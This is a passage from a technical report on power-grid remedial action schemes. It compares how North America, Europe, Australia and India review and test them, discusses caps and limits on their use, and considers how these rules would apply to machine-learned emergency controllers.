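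At Belo Monte, by contrast, the Brazilian operator authorised full flow after successful initial tests, and a wrongly set breaker opened. Raising the flow in steps makes such an error more likely to appear while engineers are watching and the network is ready, although it does not prevent the error. It tests how the schemes respond to the loss of both circuits only if someone causes or simulates that loss.

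AEMO's *System security and reliability in relation to Project EnergyConnect* (2026) notes that the link can reduce the supply risk from the retirement of two South Australian power stations, Torrens Island B and Osborne. AEMO is keeping limits on Heywood's flows until the second stage is complete, even though waiting delays some of this benefit.

### India's yearly mock tests

India's Central Electricity Regulatory Commission sets requirements for system protection schemes in its 2023 Indian Electricity Grid Code. Each scheme must have redundant input measurements and redundant communication paths up to the equipment it controls. At least once a year, the regional or national load despatch centre, which operates the grid, must review the scheme's settings and functions using power-flow studies, dynamic studies and mock testing. The centre consults the regional power committee, a body of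 utilities and grid operators, and sends the committee a report that includes any shortcomings.

A yearly study could catch a network change up to four years earlier than NERC's five-year evaluation. A mock test covers only the equipment the signal reaches, so blocking the final trip leaves the breaker untested. A national summary of the test results is hard to find, so it is unclear how many schemes receive the required test each year or how many fail it.

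After a real operation, the companies involved have three days to submit a detailed report, compared with NERC's 120 days for a full analysis. The grid code also applies three performance indices to these schemes:

Dependability = Nc / (Nc + Nf)

Security = Nc / (Nc + Nu)

Reliability = Nc / (Nc + Ni)

Nc is the number of correct operations, Nf the number of failures to operate, Nu the number of unwanted operations, and Ni the total of Nf and Nu. A scheme with eight correct operations, two failures to operate and one unwanted operation scores 0.80 for dependability, 0.89 for security and 0.73 for reliability.

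The separate dependability and security scores are more informative than the combined score, but they work badly for schemes that rarely act. A scheme that has never had a real event to respond to has no dependability score, because the formula divides zero by zero. The security score also ignores how long a scheme has been armed. One false trip in 20 years gives such a scheme a security score of zero, the same as a false trip every week.

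### How the rules compare

No controlled comparison shows which system prevents more blackouts. The networks differ, the definitions cover different equipment, and none of the four regions publishes a complete count of successes and failures. Among the written rules, India's have the shortest intervals, NERC's have the clearest test for a failed component, and Australia's guidelines cover interactions between schemes in the most detail. Europe's rule depends most on each operator's judgement.

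| | North America | European Union | Australia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Reliability coordinator | No outside approval in Article 37; operators coordinate with neighbours | Affected network companies and AEMO, under the guidelines | Scheme provisions name no separate approver; load despatch centre reviews with the regional committee |
| Failure criterion | Network meets set limits after one component fails or malfunctions, except for limited impact schemes | Reliability comparable to primary protection; effects of incorrect functioning evaluated | Event plus scheme failure must not be credible; duplication depends on consequences | Redundant measurements and communication paths |
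| Repeat studies | At least every 5 years | Protection strategy at least every 5 years | Yearly planning review; yearly system review covers selected risks | At least yearly |
| Repeat tests | Every 6 years, or 12 for limited impact | No interval in Article 37 | No interval in the draft guidelines | Mock test at least yearly |
| Are results public? | Mostly not | No publication duty in Article 37 | Partly, through risk reviews and incident reports | Reports go to regional committees; no national summary found |

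## Limits on using schemes in place of new transmission lines

A scheme can pass every review and test and still be a poor substitute for a new transmission line. Planners therefore limit how much generation a scheme may trip, how complicated it may become and how long the network may depend on it. California has connected thousands of megawatts of generation that relies on schemes, while Texas accepts them mainly as a temporary measure.

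### What a scheme saves

Operators normally leave spare room on each line for the power that would shift onto it if another line failed. *Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) to Quickly and Affordably Connect New Generation* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a consultants' presentation to FERC's staff, gives the example of a 1,000 MW customer served by lines that can each carry 500 MW. Without a scheme, the customer needs three lines, so that two can carry the full load if one fails. With a scheme, two fully loaded lines are enough, because the scheme cuts the customer's load to 500 MW if one fails.

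A remedial action scheme can let a utility avoid building a third line by running two equal lines at full capacity. If one of them trips and the scheme fails to act, the other has to carry twice its capacity. With three lines, the remaining two could carry the same load without any scheme acting.

The largest capacity figure comes from an analysis by CAISO, California's grid operator. According to Levitt and colleagues, CAISO credits schemes with enabling 21,000 MW of new renewable plants to connect. Some of those plants would presumably have connected later through new lines, so the net gain is smaller.

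From 1987, PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, used a scheme to manage stability limits at Artificial Island, the site of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. In 2013 it set out to eliminate the scheme's complexity, and in 2015 it recommended $275 million of upgrades, including a line under the Delaware River. The line's completion in 2020 led to a modification of the scheme, so part of it may have remained in place. Levitt and colleagues do not give the scheme's own cost, and the upgrades may have had other benefits, but the case shows how much a planner may recommend spending to avoid relying on one scheme.

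A rough calculation shows when such a line pays for itself. Suppose the upgrades cost 7 per cent of their price each year, or about $19 million, and a failure of the scheme would cause $1 billion of damage. If the triggering event happens once in ten years, the line is worth building on these grounds only if the scheme would fail in more than 19 per cent of events. Most engineers would expect a far lower failure rate, but ten correct operations in a row are consistent with a rate of up to 26 per cent, so a good record may not show that the rate is below 19 per cent. The calculation also leaves out false trips and the line's other uses, both of which favour the line.

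Using their British model, Calvo and colleagues also found in favour of schemes, but they compared a scheme with curtailing wind power, not with building a line.

### Caps on tripped generation

In California, a scheme may trip no more than 1,150 MW after the loss of a single element, or 1,400 MW after a double contingency. The lower limit, which came up in the consultation for CAISO's *Planning Standards Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines Update*, is roughly the output of one reactor at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. A four-unit plant whose scheme armed three units, one of them as a precaution, and could trip 900 MW would be within both limits.

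The caps keep down the cost of contingency reserves, the spare capacity that operators hold ready to replace lost generation. The *2026 ISO Planning Standards Update* (2026) explains that CAISO has applied the same ceilings to generation connected through one or two circuits, because a larger possible loss would require more reserves. If a bigger scheme raised the reserve requirement by 300 MW in every hour of the year, the extra reserves would cost about $26 million a year at a hypothetical price of $10 per megawatt-hour. Customers across the grid might pay that cost so that one generating company could export more power.

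WECC's limit is the largest loss of generation that planners design the western grid to survive. WECC takes the figure from the grid's Resource Loss Protection Criteria and presents the limit as good practice, not a requirement. The limit protects frequency across the whole grid, while California's caps protect reserves in one operator's area, so a scheme could meet the limit and still exceed the caps.

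### Caps on complexity

CAISO did not change its guidelines on schemes between 2002 and 2023, even as it came to use more schemes than any other grid operator of its kind in North America. In *Decision on ISO Planning Standards*, a memo to the board, CAISO vice president Millar (2023) warned that features acceptable individually could combine into logic too complicated for the electricity market to handle. He saw "real reliability risks" if CAISO kept adding schemes in the same way.

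His main concern was a loop in the market software, which schedules generators by repeated calculation. If the software schedules the four-unit plant at 1,200 MW, the scheme would have to act after an outage, so the software lowers the schedule to avoid triggering it. In the next calculation, the scheme no longer applies at the lower output, so the software raises the schedule to 1,200 MW again, and the cycle repeats without reaching a solution.

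The CAISO board approved new guidelines on 2 February 2023. To prevent the loop, CAISO counts each generator at the maximum output its connection allows, whatever it is producing at the time. Suppose eight solar farms of 200 MW each share a corridor. Under the 1,150 MW cap, the scheme can include only five of them, or 1,000 MW, even on a cloudy afternoon when all eight are at half output and produce 800 MW in total. CAISO accepts this cruder scheme because its market can model it, whereas PacifiCorp's engineers added measurements at Jim Bridger so that the scheme there would trip less.

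Another guideline requires the generation or load that a scheme trips to be at least 10 per cent effective, so tripping 100 MW must reduce the flow on the overloaded line by at least 10 MW. At exactly 10 per cent, a scheme that used the whole 1,150 MW cap would relieve the line by only 115 MW. A scheme should also not monitor equipment more than one substation from where the generation connects, because distant monitoring needs more communication equipment. A scheme can be designed to trip a battery either when the battery is charging or when it is discharging, but not both.

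CAISO can relax these rules while a company completes an approved line, and it allows more flexibility for multiple outages that its market does not model. After the developer AES objected to the one-substation rule, CAISO agreed to relax it for highly effective generation if this does not complicate operations. San Diego Gas & Electric wanted some of the guidelines to become firm standards, or at least a record of the schemes that depart from them. Millar reports that CAISO agreed to track new schemes and review existing ones. Without such a record, no one might notice the combined effect of exceptions that each look reasonable.

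### Temporary and last-resort use

Other American operators differ from California mainly on whether a scheme can be permanent. The following table gives the consultants' interpretation of each operator's policy, which they describe as their current understanding:

| Operator | May a scheme replace an upgrade? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CAISO (California) | Yes | Cannot shed firm load for a new generator unless the customers agree and the generator pays |
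| ERCOT (Texas) | Only for a problem expected to last less than five years | Planners always study a case without the scheme |
| ISO New England | For ordinary contingencies, only in narrow cases | Also allowed for extreme contingencies |
| MISO (central states) | Possibly, but it should be temporary | Criteria unclear |
| NYISO (New York) | Not a permanent one | For temporary conditions, such as a delayed project, and severe outages |
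| PJM (mid-Atlantic) | Only together with upgrades | Cannot shed load |
| SPP (central plains) | Yes, if no other process requires an upgrade | At most 200 MW of load and 600 MW of generation |

New England allows a scheme in three narrow cases: the loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers, a problem confined to a limited local area, and a problem that occurs when equipment is already out of service. SPP also allows a scheme for 30 months while a company builds a particular upgrade.

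These operators would treat the four-unit plant's scheme differently. California's could accept it permanently, while Texas's would ask when the third line would be built. Tripping two units would use all of SPP's 600 MW allowance. If SPP counts everything a scheme can trip, the owners could not arm a third unit to cover a stuck breaker and would need a more reliable way to trip the first two. A cap meant to limit the harm from a false trip can therefore make the scheme more likely to fail when it is needed.

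A time limit on a scheme helps only if someone builds the line. The Artificial Island scheme had been in use for 33 years when the new line opened. Texas's rule that planners must always study a case without the scheme is useful because planners continue to see that the upgrade is missing, even when the scheme works well and nobody has an urgent reason to replace it.

### Many acceptable schemes together

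The more schemes a network has, the more often one of them will malfunction. If each scheme trips falsely once in 20 years on average, an operator with 20 schemes can expect about one false trip a year. Southern California Edison has installed 20 schemes. Zhang and Rodriguez report that local schemes monitor almost all the bulk power lines that bring generation or imports into the Los Angeles basin, and that interactions between schemes in the same area are becoming more frequent.

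Several schemes may also depend on the same power plants. The list of 27 major western schemes from AESO, though old, shows how the overlap arises:

- Schemes on two different paths trip the Jim Bridger plant.
- The Libby and Noxon plants in Montana serve schemes for the path west of Hatwai and for the path from Montana to the north-west.
- Generators in the north-west trip for both the California–Oregon Intertie and the direct-current line that runs beside it.
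- A scheme on the lower Snake River triggers the Western Montana scheme as part of its own action.

Schemes used in place of new lines can fall short if they have to act together, for example if two count on shedding the same load. Limiting how much each scheme can trip does not prevent such conflicts. In California, two schemes that each trip 1,150 MW would both be within the cap for a single contingency. If both acted in the same disturbance, the grid would lose 2,300 MW, well above the 1,400 MW that CAISO allows for a double contingency.

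Reliance on these schemes also becomes hard to reverse. AESO lists remedial action as necessary to achieve the rated capability of the Alberta–British Columbia path and the path between northern and southern California. Once companies have built plants and signed contracts around those ratings, removing the schemes would mean either reducing the flows or building the lines the schemes replaced.

In August 2026, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) made a related argument about voltage limits, objecting in CAISO's *Comments on Issue paper and July 27 meeting* (2026) to the use of operators' real-time limits as planning criteria. PG&E argued that planners would then find fewer problems that justify new equipment, and operators would have to compensate with switching and other corrective action. The same could happen with schemes, since a planning study that assumes every scheme works will find less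 need for new lines.

### The case for wider use

Supporters argue that waiting for a line also has drawbacks. A finished solar farm that cannot export power does nothing to prevent a shortage, and Levitt and colleagues expect faster connections to ease shortages and lower prices. A temporary scheme can let a plant operate during the years it takes to build the line.

Levitt and colleagues go further and say that properly managed schemes increase reliability by giving operators another response to an outage. This is true if the flows stay the same. If the four-unit plant stayed at 700 MW and its owners added a scheme as a backup, the network would be safer. If they used the scheme to raise exports to 1,200 MW, the network would depend on a scheme it did not need before. The reliability claim is therefore weakest for the second use, which has the stronger economic case because it avoids building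 a new line.

The consultants accept that complex schemes need limits. They recommend simple designs and separate zones, so that schemes do not interact strongly, and acknowledge that heavier use may require more staff and better software. Edison's approach is to centralise its schemes, so that one controller can account for a cluster of power plants and avoid tripping too many of them. This should reduce conflicts between the schemes the controller runs, but it cannot coordinate schemes it has no information about.

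Developers worry more about the limits than about the schemes. CalWEA (2022), California's wind energy association, generally supported simpler designs but warned that the new guidelines could change which upgrades a queued project needed, what they cost and when the project could connect. Others in CAISO's 2022 consultation feared that lowering the 1,150 MW cap could force generators to hold back output for years. In August 2026 ACP-California, a clean power industry group, asked CAISO for more detail because changes to the criteria can affect how much generation may share one connecting line. These objections show that a cap has drawbacks, which a planner should weigh against the reserves and reliability it protects, but they do not show that the caps are too low.

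### Data centres and other large loads

Most of the schemes discussed so far let generators export more. Demand from data centres has increased interest in schemes that disconnect customers instead. In a 2026 order, FERC called the increases in requests for transmission service to large loads "unprecedented" and considered extending new kinds of service to large loads that can be flexible.

Maintenance is where a scheme helps such a customer most. The consultants' 1,000 MW customer has three lines, which can withstand the loss of any one. When one is out for several weeks of work, the other two can carry the full load but have no room for another failure. The options are:

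| Approach | Lines needed | Load served during the work | Load served if a second line fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build another line | 4 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Cut the load in advance | 3 | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Arm a scheme | 3 | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |

If the work lasts six weeks, the customer loses about 500,000 MWh when its load is cut in advance. With a scheme, it would lose 5,000 MWh if a second failure occurred and lasted ten hours, and usually there will be no second failure. The scheme is also unarmed for the rest of the year, so it has much less opportunity to trip falsely. Arming a scheme only during such work seems a better use of it than arming it permanently on a corridor that is always full.

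An on-site battery could reduce the customer's draw from the grid without interrupting its computers, if it kept enough charge for the event. A data centre beside its own power plant could instead use a relay that cuts the load if a generating unit fails and the site starts to draw too much from the grid. Levitt and colleagues note that engineers often call this device just a relay because it monitors and controls private equipment. The name could matter because PRC-012-2 requires a review only for equipment that meets NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme. Levitt and colleagues also cite Deer Park in Australia as a case of AEMO using similar schemes to connect large loads before network upgrades are ready.

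California is still deciding how much disconnection of large loads to accept. Under its planning standards, no single contingency should disconnect more than 250 MW of load, and a substation serving 100 MW or more should normally have at least two lines in service. In July 2026 CAISO proposed to clarify that both rules cover only distribution loads, meaning ordinary customers on local networks. The rules would then not apply to a 400 MW data centre connected directly to the transmission network. There is a reasonable case for this, because data centre owners, unlike most households, can decide how much backup to buy.

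But the grid must also withstand the sudden loss of demand, which leaves too much generation running and can raise frequency and voltage. PG&E supported the clarification but asked how it would work for substations that serve both kinds of customer, and for clusters of large loads that are each below the threshold. For example, if one fault or scheme disconnected three 200 MW data centres on the same corridor, the grid would lose 600 MW of demand.

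The same review covers the caps on tripped generation, which CAISO says need another look because the system has grown and standards have changed. CAISO's *ISO Planning Standards Update* (2026) announced the draft final proposal, posted on 10 September 2026. Comments closed on 1 October, and CAISO lists board approval for 28 October, so in early October any change to the caps or to the 250 MW rule was still only a proposal.

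## What this practice offers for controllers that learn from data

The rules and tests for remedial action schemes are designed for logic written by engineers. In a learned controller, a computer derives the decision rule by fitting a formula or a neural network to past measurements or simulated events. At the four-unit plant, such a model could recommend an arming level to the dispatcher, set the level automatically, or choose how many units to trip after a line opens. A dispatcher has time to question a bad recommendation, but a bad choice of how many units to trip takes effect within a fraction of a second.

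There seems to be no public record of a learned controller passing a scheme review, under PRC-012-2 or elsewhere. One may have passed without public notice, since access to scheme databases is restricted and approvals leave few public documents. The best-documented projects are prototypes that researchers have tested in simulation.

### Recommending an arming level

Dispatchers who arm schemes manually already follow recommendations, often from the control-centre computer. WECC suggests that designers consider giving them a lookup table as a backup. If a learned model replaced the computer's calculation, the table would also help dispatchers notice unusual recommendations. If the table lists an arming level of 700 MW and the model recommends 820 MW, the dispatcher can ask why before accepting the model's figure.

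*Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (2017) proposed a model that ranks possible remedial actions for dispatchers by cost. The model would first imitate operators' past decisions, then practise on millions of situations generated by the simulator of RTE, the French grid operator. Switching lines would usually rank ahead of paying generators to change their output because it costs much less. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar role, in which the software makes recommendations and operators decide.

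Human approval of a model's recommendations is a safeguard only if the person can recognise a bad one. Before the Wyoming disturbance of 2025, operators at RC West doubted a correct warning because their software had produced so many false ones. A model that is nearly always right could instead make dispatchers too trusting, since someone who has accepted 500 good recommendations has little reason to check the next. The owner still has to validate the model, and should record how often dispatchers reject its recommendations and whether they were right to do so.

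### Setting arming levels at Jim Bridger

The most detailed public attempt to learn arming levels is the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) project on the Jim Bridger scheme. The project yielded 116 usable series of stability simulations. From each series, Fan and colleagues took the case at the stability limit and tried to predict its flow from other measurements.

The team extracted 100 values from each case, including 74 voltage magnitudes and angles and 12 path flow measurements. With nearly as many candidate inputs as cases, a formula can fit the data almost perfectly by chance, so they ranked the inputs and kept the most useful. Path flows and voltage magnitudes contributed most to the predictions.

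The team compared a neural network with linear regression, which predicts the limit from a weighted sum of the inputs. Linear regression did better, which the team attributed to the shortage of usable cases. The fitted equation is also easier to review because it has the same form as the scheme's existing arming equation. Engineers can see how much each measurement contributes and may be able to load new coefficients without rewriting the controller's logic.

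The published comparison of predictions with simulated results covers only 12 randomly selected cases. If an engineer marked each prediction as a pass or a fail and all 12 passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Many of the selected inputs rose and fell together. When two flows nearly always move together, regression cannot separate their effects and may assign the weight to the wrong one. The predictions stay accurate until an outage makes the two flows diverge, which is when the scheme is most likely to depend on them.

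Ordinary regression also fits the middle of the data, so its predictions are too high about as often as they are too low. An arming level that is too high leaves the scheme unarmed when the network needs it. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 MW, the owner would have to lower every predicted level by about 47 MW to keep 99 per cent of them at or below the true limit.

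Fan's team and the utilities chose to validate the coefficients by simulation because an online test would have required a second, stand-alone scheme. Engineers from PacifiCorp and Idaho Power tried the software on a laboratory server. PNNL later reported a US patent granted in June 2021 and a demonstration with both utilities, but neither shows that PacifiCorp loaded the new coefficients into its live controllers.

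### Choosing the emergency action

Most research on learned emergency control uses reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error in a simulator. The simulator creates a fault, the controller reads the voltages and chooses how much load to shed, and a formula scores the result. Over many faults, the training procedure adjusts the controller towards actions that score well.

The scoring formula sets the balance between dependability and security, so a reviewer would need to see it. If it penalises lost load heavily and slow voltage recovery lightly, the controller will tend to shed too little. The choice of training faults also affects this balance. If nearly all of them require load shedding, the controller has few examples from which to learn not to act on harmless disturbances.

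Early experiments covered generator braking and low-voltage load shedding on a four-generator network and a standard test network with 39 buses, or connection points. PNNL (2019) and PNNL (2021) both presented the algorithm as decision support for operators, and the latter noted that some tools regarded as "real time" lag 5 to 15 minutes behind events. According to PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2024), the technology can cut emergency control time from minutes to seconds. That might be fast enough for a slow voltage collapse, but it would be far too slow for the 83-millisecond deadline at Jim Bridger.

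The trade blog TMCnet attributes more specific results to PNNL: a response within milliseconds, a 16 per cent improvement in recovery time, and 20 to 65 per cent fewer customers affected in simulation. TMCnet is a weak source, and the percentages mean little without knowing the test network and the control used for comparison. The response time in milliseconds may cover only the calculation, and the one in seconds the whole response.

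Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the voltage-recovery criteria into the score. In their case studies, the learned controller acted sooner and more effectively than a conventional undervoltage relay. The relay is an easy baseline to beat because it responds only to the voltage at its own location. A fairer test would compare the controller with a well-tuned central scheme that uses the same measurements.

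Another PNNL project, *Physics-informed Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Generator Out-of-step Protection for Power Systems*, validated its method on a 300-bus test network. Recent work has extended learning to more tasks. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) aims to stop cascading outages as they develop. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) trains ten generator controllers together. Each controller exchanges information with the generators most strongly connected to its own after the fault, so the method depends on knowing which lines are still in service. A false switch position, like the one that disabled part of a north-eastern scheme in 2017, could make a controller exchange information with the wrong generators.

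*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) uses a nine-bus network with three loads and leaves larger systems to future work. Each training run changes every load 20 times but allows at most one large jump per load. A reviewer could see from this limit that no training run included two large jumps in the same load.

*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test that scheme owners could copy. Its controller manages 10 adjustable generators alongside 12 renewable ones, using load readings from 36 substations. After training, the researchers freeze the controller and make the loads more uncertain than in training. They also vary the quality of the load information while leaving the other inputs unchanged, which separates the effect of bad data from that of a bad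 control rule. The experiment offers little direct evidence about emergency action because the controller schedules generation over time rather than tripping it after a fault.

Several of these controllers might not need a scheme review at all, because NERC's definition excludes the job they do:

| Learned controller | Would NERC's definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Arming coefficients for Jim Bridger | Yes, as part of an existing scheme |
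| Low-voltage load shedding from a central controller | Yes, if it responds to predetermined conditions |
| Low-voltage load shedding by separate local relays | No |
| Out-of-step tripping of a generator | No |
| Ten cooperating generator controllers | Probably not, if they act through ordinary generator controls |
| Continual rescheduling of generators | Probably not, because no specified event triggers it |

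These exclusions are reasonable for familiar relays, but they depend only on a device's function, whatever method it uses. A neural network could therefore take over a generator's out-of-step protection without a review under PRC-012-2.

### Parts of the review that carry over

An outside reviewer would be at least as useful for a learned controller as for a remedial action scheme, because the controller's developers may overlook gaps in their own training data. The owners' summary of their studies should cover the cases that failed, such as the many Jim Bridger simulations that did not start properly. The review panel would also need a member who knows statistics or machine learning, since neither is among the specialities NERC recommends.

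Classification by consequence also applies to learned controllers. Under WECC's old method, planners were to ignore redundancy when they assigned a class, and they could ignore a model's claimed accuracy for the same reason. If the four-unit plant could lose 1,200 MW, the loss is the same whether a relay or a neural network causes it. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) likewise pairs uses of AI in utilities with an assessment of consequences. Caps on tripped generation also need no change, provided something outside the learned model enforces them.

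After every operation, NERC's requirement R5 calls for an analysis of whether the scheme "responded as designed". A frozen neural network would always meet this test in a trivial sense, because its stored numbers determine its output for any given input. To make the analysis meaningful, the owner would have to state the acceptable actions for each kind of event beforehand and compare the actual action with those. Engineers would also need a record of every input and of the model version in service, so that they could replay the decision.

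Lost inputs are harder to handle when a controller has more of them. WECC asks that a lost channel not cause a false operation, and a fixed scheme can meet this by ignoring the dead channel or blocking itself. A learned model may instead treat a missing value as zero, which could be a plausible flow. It therefore needs a separate signal that marks bad data and a simpler fallback rule. But if each of 200 inputs is available 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 200 are available only 82 per cent of the time. The scheme would use its fallback rule the other 18 per cent of the time, unless the owner duplicated the inputs or showed that the model works with some of them missing.

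### When testing every case becomes impossible

Suppose a fixed scheme monitors 12 lines, each open or closed, and has five arming levels. That makes 2¹² × 5 = 20,480 combinations. At one test a second, engineers could run all of them in under six hours. If a learned controller instead reads 200 analogue measurements, such as voltages and flows, testing just ten values of each would mean 10²⁰⁰ combinations, and no computer could test more than a negligible share of them.

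The difference comes partly from how a fixed scheme treats its measurements. The four-unit plant's scheme also reads an analogue quantity, the export, but sorts it into three bands, so engineers need to test only a few values near each boundary. A neural network is not guaranteed to have such bands, so a small change in one voltage might alter its action at some combination of inputs that nobody has tried.

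The output of some learned controllers is easy to bound. In a linear formula, each input raises or lowers the result in proportion to its weight, so an engineer can find the highest possible arming level by setting every input with a positive weight to its maximum and every input with a negative weight to its minimum. With 200 inputs, that takes 200 multiplications. Tools can calculate similar bounds for some neural networks, but the computation grows quickly with the network's size. A bound guarantees that the output stays within a range, but not that the output is correct.

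Random sampling is the usual substitute. If 20,480 random simulations produced no wrong action, the failure rate would be below about 0.015 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That is far more evidence than a single scheme's few real operations can provide, but the bound applies only to conditions drawn in the same way from the same network model. In Argentina in 2019, the Campana end of the line opened first, and a million simulations in which all three ends opened together would not have tested that case.

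### "Predetermined" conditions and retraining

NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme requires the conditions to be "predetermined" but not the actions. A learned controller at the four-unit plant that acts only after one of the two lines opens would therefore fit the definition, even if nobody listed its actions in advance.

A controller that learns for itself what counts as an emergency is harder to classify under PRC-012-2. Its owner could argue that the standard does not apply because nobody predetermined the conditions that trigger it. A regulator could reply that freezing the model fixes in advance every combination of inputs that makes it act, even if nobody can list them. The regulator's reading is better for reliability, since otherwise an owner could avoid review by making the triggering conditions harder to describe. The standard's wording does not settle the question, but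 NERC could settle it with one sentence of guidance.

The rules on functional modification leave a similar gap. A scheme must be reviewed again if its logic changes, but not if only its arming level changes. Retraining can resemble either kind of change. A small shift in one coefficient of a refitted linear formula resembles a new arming level, but retraining a neural network may change thousands of stored numbers that make up its logic. An owner could also describe almost any retraining as the correction of a logic error, which is exempt from review.

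Retraining a neural network is most naturally read as a change of logic, because it can alter the action for conditions unrelated to the reason for retraining. NERC limits the review of a modified scheme to the modification, but a reviewer may not be able to safely leave out any part of a retrained network. If the model is frozen, its output still varies with the measurements, as the Jim Bridger arming levels already do every 200 milliseconds, but the approved rule stays the same.

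If every retraining needed a review and each review took the full four months, an owner who retrained weekly would have about 17 versions under review at once. The coordinator could instead approve limits on retraining in advance. For example, the owner might put a new version into service without a full review if, in a fixed set of test cases, it chose the same actions as the old version and never armed later. Someone independent should hold the test cases, since a developer who knows them could train the model to pass.

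*Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* explores controllers that adjust quickly to new conditions. If adjusting means rewriting the stored rule, each adjustment may count as a modification. If it only changes an input describing the state of the network, the coordinator can review the whole arrangement once.

### A fixed limiter around the model

Owners could also put fixed logic between the learned model and the breakers. At the four-unit plant, the model would propose a number of units to trip, and a limiter would apply these rules:

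- Trip nothing unless separate sensors confirm that a line has opened.
- Trip at least a set minimum and at most three units.
- Use the ordinary arming table if an input is missing or the model's answer is late.

Engineers can test such a limiter completely. Its inputs are the statuses of two lines, three bands of export, a flag for bad or late data, and a proposal of zero to four units. These make 120 combinations, which would take two minutes to test at one per second. The number of combinations stays the same however many measurements feed the model.

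Choosing the minimum number of units to trip is the difficult part. Suppose the plant exports 1,000 MW from four equally loaded units. On a hot day the remaining line can carry 650 MW, so the scheme must trip two units. On a cool day the line can carry 800 MW, and tripping one unit is enough.

| Minimum in the limiter | Cool day, model correctly proposes one unit | Hot day, model wrongly proposes one unit |
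|---|---|---|
| Two units | Trips 250 MW more than necessary | Line carries 500 MW and is safe |
| One unit | Line carries 750 MW and is safe | Line carries 750 MW, 100 MW over its limit |

The limiter catches the dangerous error only with the strict minimum and keeps the benefit of the model only with the loose one. In this example, the owner could avoid this choice by connecting a thermometer to the fixed logic, which would make a learned model unnecessary. Learning is more useful where the limit depends on many measurements at once, but a good minimum is also hard to write in those cases.

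A limiter also adds delay and parts that can fail. One as slow as the supervisory unit at Jim Bridger, which takes about 12 milliseconds, would use more than half of that scheme's 22-millisecond margin. The limiter would also need its own sensors, because a false reading from a shared sensor could cause errors in both the limiter and the model.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020) is part of the research on building safety into a controller's training. This approach could reduce how often a limiter has to intervene, but a reviewer would still have to verify the trained controller, whereas the limiter's rules are short enough to read.

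### Regulators' positions

NERC does not appear to have a reliability standard specifically for learned controllers. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the US Department of Energy after an executive order of October 2023, focuses on how AI could support reliability. In a March talk for industry, Texas RE (2026) covered both grid examples and ways to reduce risk. Neither the comments nor the talk is binding on a scheme's owner.

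Other guidance is similarly general. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, a company blog post by Wills, summarises the US cybersecurity agency's principles for using AI in industrial control equipment. The first two are to understand AI and to consider how to use it. A CIGRÉ working group finished a brochure on machine learning in network operation in mid-2024, partly because operators face a growing volume of data. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the IEEE's relaying committee (PSRC), lists detecting hard-to-find faults and early signs of voltage instability among the emerging uses. In both uses, the model recognises a condition, which is easier to check against records than a choice of emergency action.

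The EU AI Act of 2024, which is binding, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. This would probably cover a learned model that trips generators to prevent a collapse. A model that only recommends arming levels might be exempt if it did not materially influence decisions, though that would be hard to argue if dispatchers nearly always followed it. Schemes with rules written by engineers fall outside the Act, but those with coefficients fitted by linear regression may be borderline.

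Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Nobody can oversee a decision made within 83 milliseconds, so human oversight of a fast scheme would mean deciding when to arm or disarm it. Those decisions also carry risks, as PacifiCorp's disarmed scheme showed in 2025.

For electricity, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance, which makes it weaker than PRC-012-2 on independent review. It is clearer on retraining, because a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in the original assessment. NERC could adopt the same rule and have the reliability coordinator approve the permitted changes.

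These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and the new date for uses such as electricity supply is 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Whether the existing review is enough

One argument for keeping the present review is that PRC-012-2 mostly concerns what a scheme can do to the network, not how it reaches a decision. A coordinator could treat the learned model as one component that might produce any output the limiter allows. If the network met the R4 limits with every such output, the coordinator would not need to understand the model. Existing schemes are not fully transparent either, and a documented regression might be easier to review than the manually tuned coefficients at Jim Bridger.

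But that argument works only where the network can tolerate the model's worst permitted answer. In the hot-day example, the loose minimum lets the model overload the line, so the plant's safety depends on the model being right, which the R4 tests do not establish. Duplicate controllers running the same model would share its mistakes. More inputs also expose the scheme to more outside errors, such as false switch positions.

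The existing review therefore seems adequate for a frozen linear arming formula with a safety margin, and for a more complicated model inside a limiter that permits only actions the grid can survive. In both cases, the coordinator should treat retraining as a modification unless it has approved the limits of the change in advance. The review is not adequate for a large neural network whose choice of action must be correct to keep the grid stable. An owner who wanted to use such a model would need stronger evidence than the current rules require, and the published simulations do not yet provide it.
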